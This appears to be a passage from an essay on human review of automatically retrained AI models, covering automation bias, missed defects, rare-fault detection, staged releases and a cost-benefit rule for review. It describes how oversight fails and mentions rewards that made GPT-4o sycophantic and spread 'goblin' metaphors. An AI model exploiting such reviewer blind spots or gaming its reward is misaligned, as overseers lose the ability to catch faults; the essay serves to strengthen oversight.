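Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed. When the checks passed, they often missed the defect while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. People who approve retrained models see only the updates that passed the automatic checks, so they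 always face the harder case.

Professional reviewers miss such defects too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 change to the company's programming tool, meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a long pause. A bug cleared it again at every later step, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The change passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic released it on 26 March and fixed the bug on 10 April, after users complained. The company later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

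Reviewers do worst when a machine gives them a wrong answer first. The tendency to accept such answers is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly:

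| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly.

The EU's AI Act requires overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Doctors whose version gave some deliberately wrong suggestions scored significantly lower than those whose version gave none.

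People also trust machines selectively. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a piece of student work with a wrong mark and told them that either a colleague or an AI system had given it. More than 1,300 teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. They corrected overly generous marks about equally often in both cases. But they corrected harsh marks less often when they thought an AI had given them, which widened the study's measure of unfairness by 22 per cent. Teachers who considered themselves good with technology were among the least likely to object. If the same holds for model updates, reviewers might too readily approve an update that makes a fraud model stricter.

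Other experts trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The system was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless training can correct these mistakes.

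A reviewer who looks at the same records as the gate can also wrongly assume that their check is independent. If a manager at the courier company plotted the retrained model against the recent trips, half of them in miles, they would see a better fit and might take this as a second opinion, even though it only repeated the gate's result. The radiologists' diagnoses improved because they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI system didn't have.

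Some results are more favourable to human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking legal cases in which the defendant had not responded. Reviewers working alone did worse than the AI assistant on every legal requirement. When they had its help, they caught most of its mistakes and did better than the assistant alone on most requirements. Some reviewers accepted wrong recommendations, but the gains from correct recommendations were larger than the losses from wrong ones.

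### Rare faults and false alarms

Reviewers miss more faults when faults are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones, even though they knew how rare these were. They missed a smaller share when half the cells were cancerous.

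Adding reviewers doesn't help if they decide by majority vote and each one misses most of the faults. If each reviewer independently catches a fault with probability p, a majority of three catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each reviewer catches 48.9 per cent of faults, a majority vote of three catches 48.4 per cent, slightly fewer than one reviewer alone. In Epping and colleagues' data, groups of seven likewise missed more of the rare cancerous cells than individuals did. A better rule for rare, serious faults is to investigate if any reviewer objects. Three independent reviewers would then catch 87 per cent. They would also raise more false alarms, and the gain would be smaller in practice because reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

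American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes a warning that people who check a system every day and find nothing wrong will "tune out". Anyone who has to approve every update faces this problem, because good updates are usually much more common than bad ones. So does anyone who has to investigate drift alarms if most of them are false, as they were for the small daily batches in Singh's test. The problem is worse when the checks are difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

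The experiments on automation bias may therefore overstate how well reviewers would catch bad updates. The radiologists saw 12 errors in 40 suggestions, which gave them far more chances to notice that something was wrong than a reviewer who sees one bad update in 50.

### What helps reviewers

An operator can make faults less rare by planting some among the cases people review. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images, some of them with feedback. Of the images that needed labels, 20 per cent showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images from 20 to 50 per cent, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped, and adjusting the combined probabilities afterwards helped further.

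The operator of a retraining loop could test its reviewers by occasionally sending them an update it knows to be bad. If they caught 8 of 20 planted faults, the estimated catch rate would be 40 per cent, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software that AI builds and tests, recommends tracking this rate over time and comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often it is wrong. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing it. It also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

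Explanations are less reliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Showing evidence without a verdict seems to work better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims that an AI model was unsure about. Seeing only the evidence the model had found raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on claims the model had judged correctly, but made no significant difference on claims it had judged wrongly (64.0 per cent, compared with 61.5 without help). When people also saw the model's judgement, they relied on it too much.

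In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two most likely answers similarly helped people when the model was right but did not meaningfully help them when it was wrong. This imbalance didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

A second opinion from other software can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors considered recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a score based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which part of the display helped.

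### The case for full automation

The most obvious drawback of review is delay. While an update waits for approval, the old model stays in service, even though the operator started the loop because that model seemed to be getting worse. Some corrections can't wait at all, which is why flight engineers set limits on them in advance.

Reviewers are also scarce. A company that retrains 200 models every week and spends two hours on each review would need ten full-time reviewers, who would spend most of their time approving good updates. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. An operator could not have predicted this difference in workload from accuracy alone.

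AI reviewers are cheaper than human ones but have some of the same limits. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had a language model check financial summaries that contained planted errors. When the model could look up one figure in the original accounts, it caught a third of the errors. It caught more with more lookups, but each additional lookup helped less than the one before.

Gradual release may be the best argument for leaving out human review. The software gives the new model 1 per cent of the traffic for a day, monitors errors, and restores the old model if they increase. If a bad update would cost €1 million a day in full use, this limits the loss to about €10,000. With a reviewer who caught half of all bad updates before a full release, the average loss per bad update would be €500,000 for each day that the missed ones stayed in service. Gradual release therefore protects much better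 against faults that the monitoring can measure.

A staged release offers little protection against faults that the monitor can't measure. OpenAI's A/B test was already a small release, and it made the sycophantic model look good. A rule that expanded the release as long as users were happy would have expanded this one. The bug in Anthropic's programming tool would probably have got through too, because at first neither the company's tests nor its own use of the tool reproduced the problem.

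A slow release can still help if people use the time to check for problems. In April 2026 Anthropic told its model to keep its answers short, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, found that scores on one had dropped by 3 per cent, and reversed the change four days after releasing it. For any change that might make the model less capable, Anthropic now plans gradual releases and "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before wider release.

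### When review pays for itself

Reviewing an update before release is worthwhile if

p × c × D > K + W

Here p is the chance that an update is bad although it passed the gate, c is the chance that the reviewer catches it and D is the damage it would otherwise do. K is the cost of the delay and W is the cost of the reviewer's time. The table applies this rule to two systems, with made-up figures:

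| | Fraud model, retrained daily | Hospital risk model, retrained yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad update (p) | 2% | 30% |
| Chance that the reviewer catches it (c) | 40% | 50% |
| Damage (D) | €20,000 | €3,000,000 |
| Expected saving (p × c × D) | €160 | €450,000 |
| Cost of delay (K) | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Reviewer's time (W) | €150 | €4,000 |
| Net result of review | −€4,990 | +€441,000 |

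Delay is expensive for the fraud model, and gradual release and automatic rollback already keep the damage from a bad update small. Even a reviewer who caught every bad update would save only €400 a day. Without automatic rollback, a bad update might do much more damage, and review would save more than it costs once that damage exceeded about €640,000.

This estimate uses the hospital whose model retrained on treated patients and stopped flagging patients like them. The damage is 300 extra complications in a year, at €10,000 each, not counting the patients' suffering. A short wait for review does little harm because the old model still works. Review would save more money than it costs even if the reviewer caught only 2 per cent of bad updates.

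The value of c is the chance that the reviewer notices the fault multiplied by the chance that an objection stops the release, so it depends on the reviewer's authority as well as skill. In the GPT-4o case, some testers noticed something was wrong, but the objection had no effect, so c was zero. The value also depends on what the reviewer sees. If the hospital's reviewer saw only the gate's result, c would be close to zero, because the new model did match the recent records better.

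The rule leaves out good updates that the reviewer rejects by mistake. If the fraud team's reviewer wrongly rejected one good update in ten, and each rejection delayed the update by another day, the average cost of a review would rise by about €490. An operator can estimate p from past rollbacks and c from planted faults. D is the hardest to estimate, because the worst damage may come from a kind of fault that hasn't happened yet.

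### Where to put the checkpoint

The approval of a finished update is only one of the places where a person can step in.

| Checkpoint | Faults a person might catch | What the reviewer needs to see | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing the alarm | Broken data, or a change that the system itself caused | Raw records from before and after the change, logs of software changes and of what people did with the predictions, an anchor reading | The old model stays in use |
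| Approving the update | Worse behaviour that the gate doesn't measure | Cases on which the old and new models disagree, results on data from outside the loop, testers' objections | The old model stays in use, at every update |
| Changing the signal or threshold | A score that rewards the wrong thing | Examples that the old and new signals rank differently, a replay on past data | Usually small, because the old signal still works |
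| Auditing after release | Faults that appear only in wide use | A random sample of real outputs, users' complaints, a list of what each version changed | None, but users meet the fault first |

A person who investigates the cause of a drift alarm can often find the fault with very little data. At the courier company, someone who compared a few trips on the same route would see a distance of 10 before the app update and 6.2 after it, and might well suspect that the app had switched from kilometres to miles. A reviewer who saw only the retrained model and its improved score would see no sign of the switch. The software can train a candidate model during the investigation, so if the drift reflects a real change in the world, the review needn't delay the correction much.

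Niloofar, Lazarova-Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Human-in-the-Loop Cognitive Digital Twins*, also want experts to contribute at several points in a digital twin's update loop. They note that software can find meaningless relationships when it lacks a variable. For example, without data on age, it could link children's height to the number of words they know, though both simply increase with age. They suggest that a loop may not need to explain its results while it is only checking its model against data, but that explanations become vital once it acts on the real system. The first stage seems to need explanations too, since a simulator can fit the data well with parameters that are physically wrong.

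When people review an update before approving it, which examples they see matters more than how many. Suppose the old and new models disagree on 300 of 10,000 cases. A random sample of 50 would include only one or two of these, so the reviewer would spend most of the time on cases the update didn't affect. Drawing the 50 from the 300 would show what had changed but leave out cases that both models get wrong, so the reviewer would still need a few random ones. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, similarly says that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are.

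Changes to the signal deserve more attention than individual updates because they affect every later update. Suppose the fraud team wants to change the score that its loop optimises. A faulty score might cost €20,000 a day for 30 days, because the automatic rollback relies on the same score and wouldn't react. If the chance of a faulty score is 10 per cent and a reviewer would catch it 40 per cent of the time, review saves €24,000 on average. Two days of the reviewer's time cost €1,200, and the loop can keep retraining with the old score during the review. The team should therefore review this change, even though it shouldn't review its daily updates. The thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o and Cursor's repairs to Composer's rewards were both changes of this kind.

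An audit after release can find faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began to investigate its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its metaphors asked the team to count those words too. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent. No test score had dropped, and a single mention in an answer does no harm.

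The cause became clear only after GPT-5.4, when mentions of goblins rose again. A "Nerdy" personality that users could choose accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. The reward for that personality had favoured answers with creatures in them, and the pattern had spread to answers given without the personality. OpenAI had also trained the model on some of its own outputs, which reinforced the pattern.

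Auditors who review only what a monitor has flagged can't find faults like this. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in the main US food-aid programme. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary reviews, which also cover unflagged cases, raised the number to 25. When the AI flagged all of those errors, adding ordinary reviews raised the number from 21 to 27, a smaller gain.

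An audit can still come too late for the next model. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it traced the goblins to the reward. Employees who tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.
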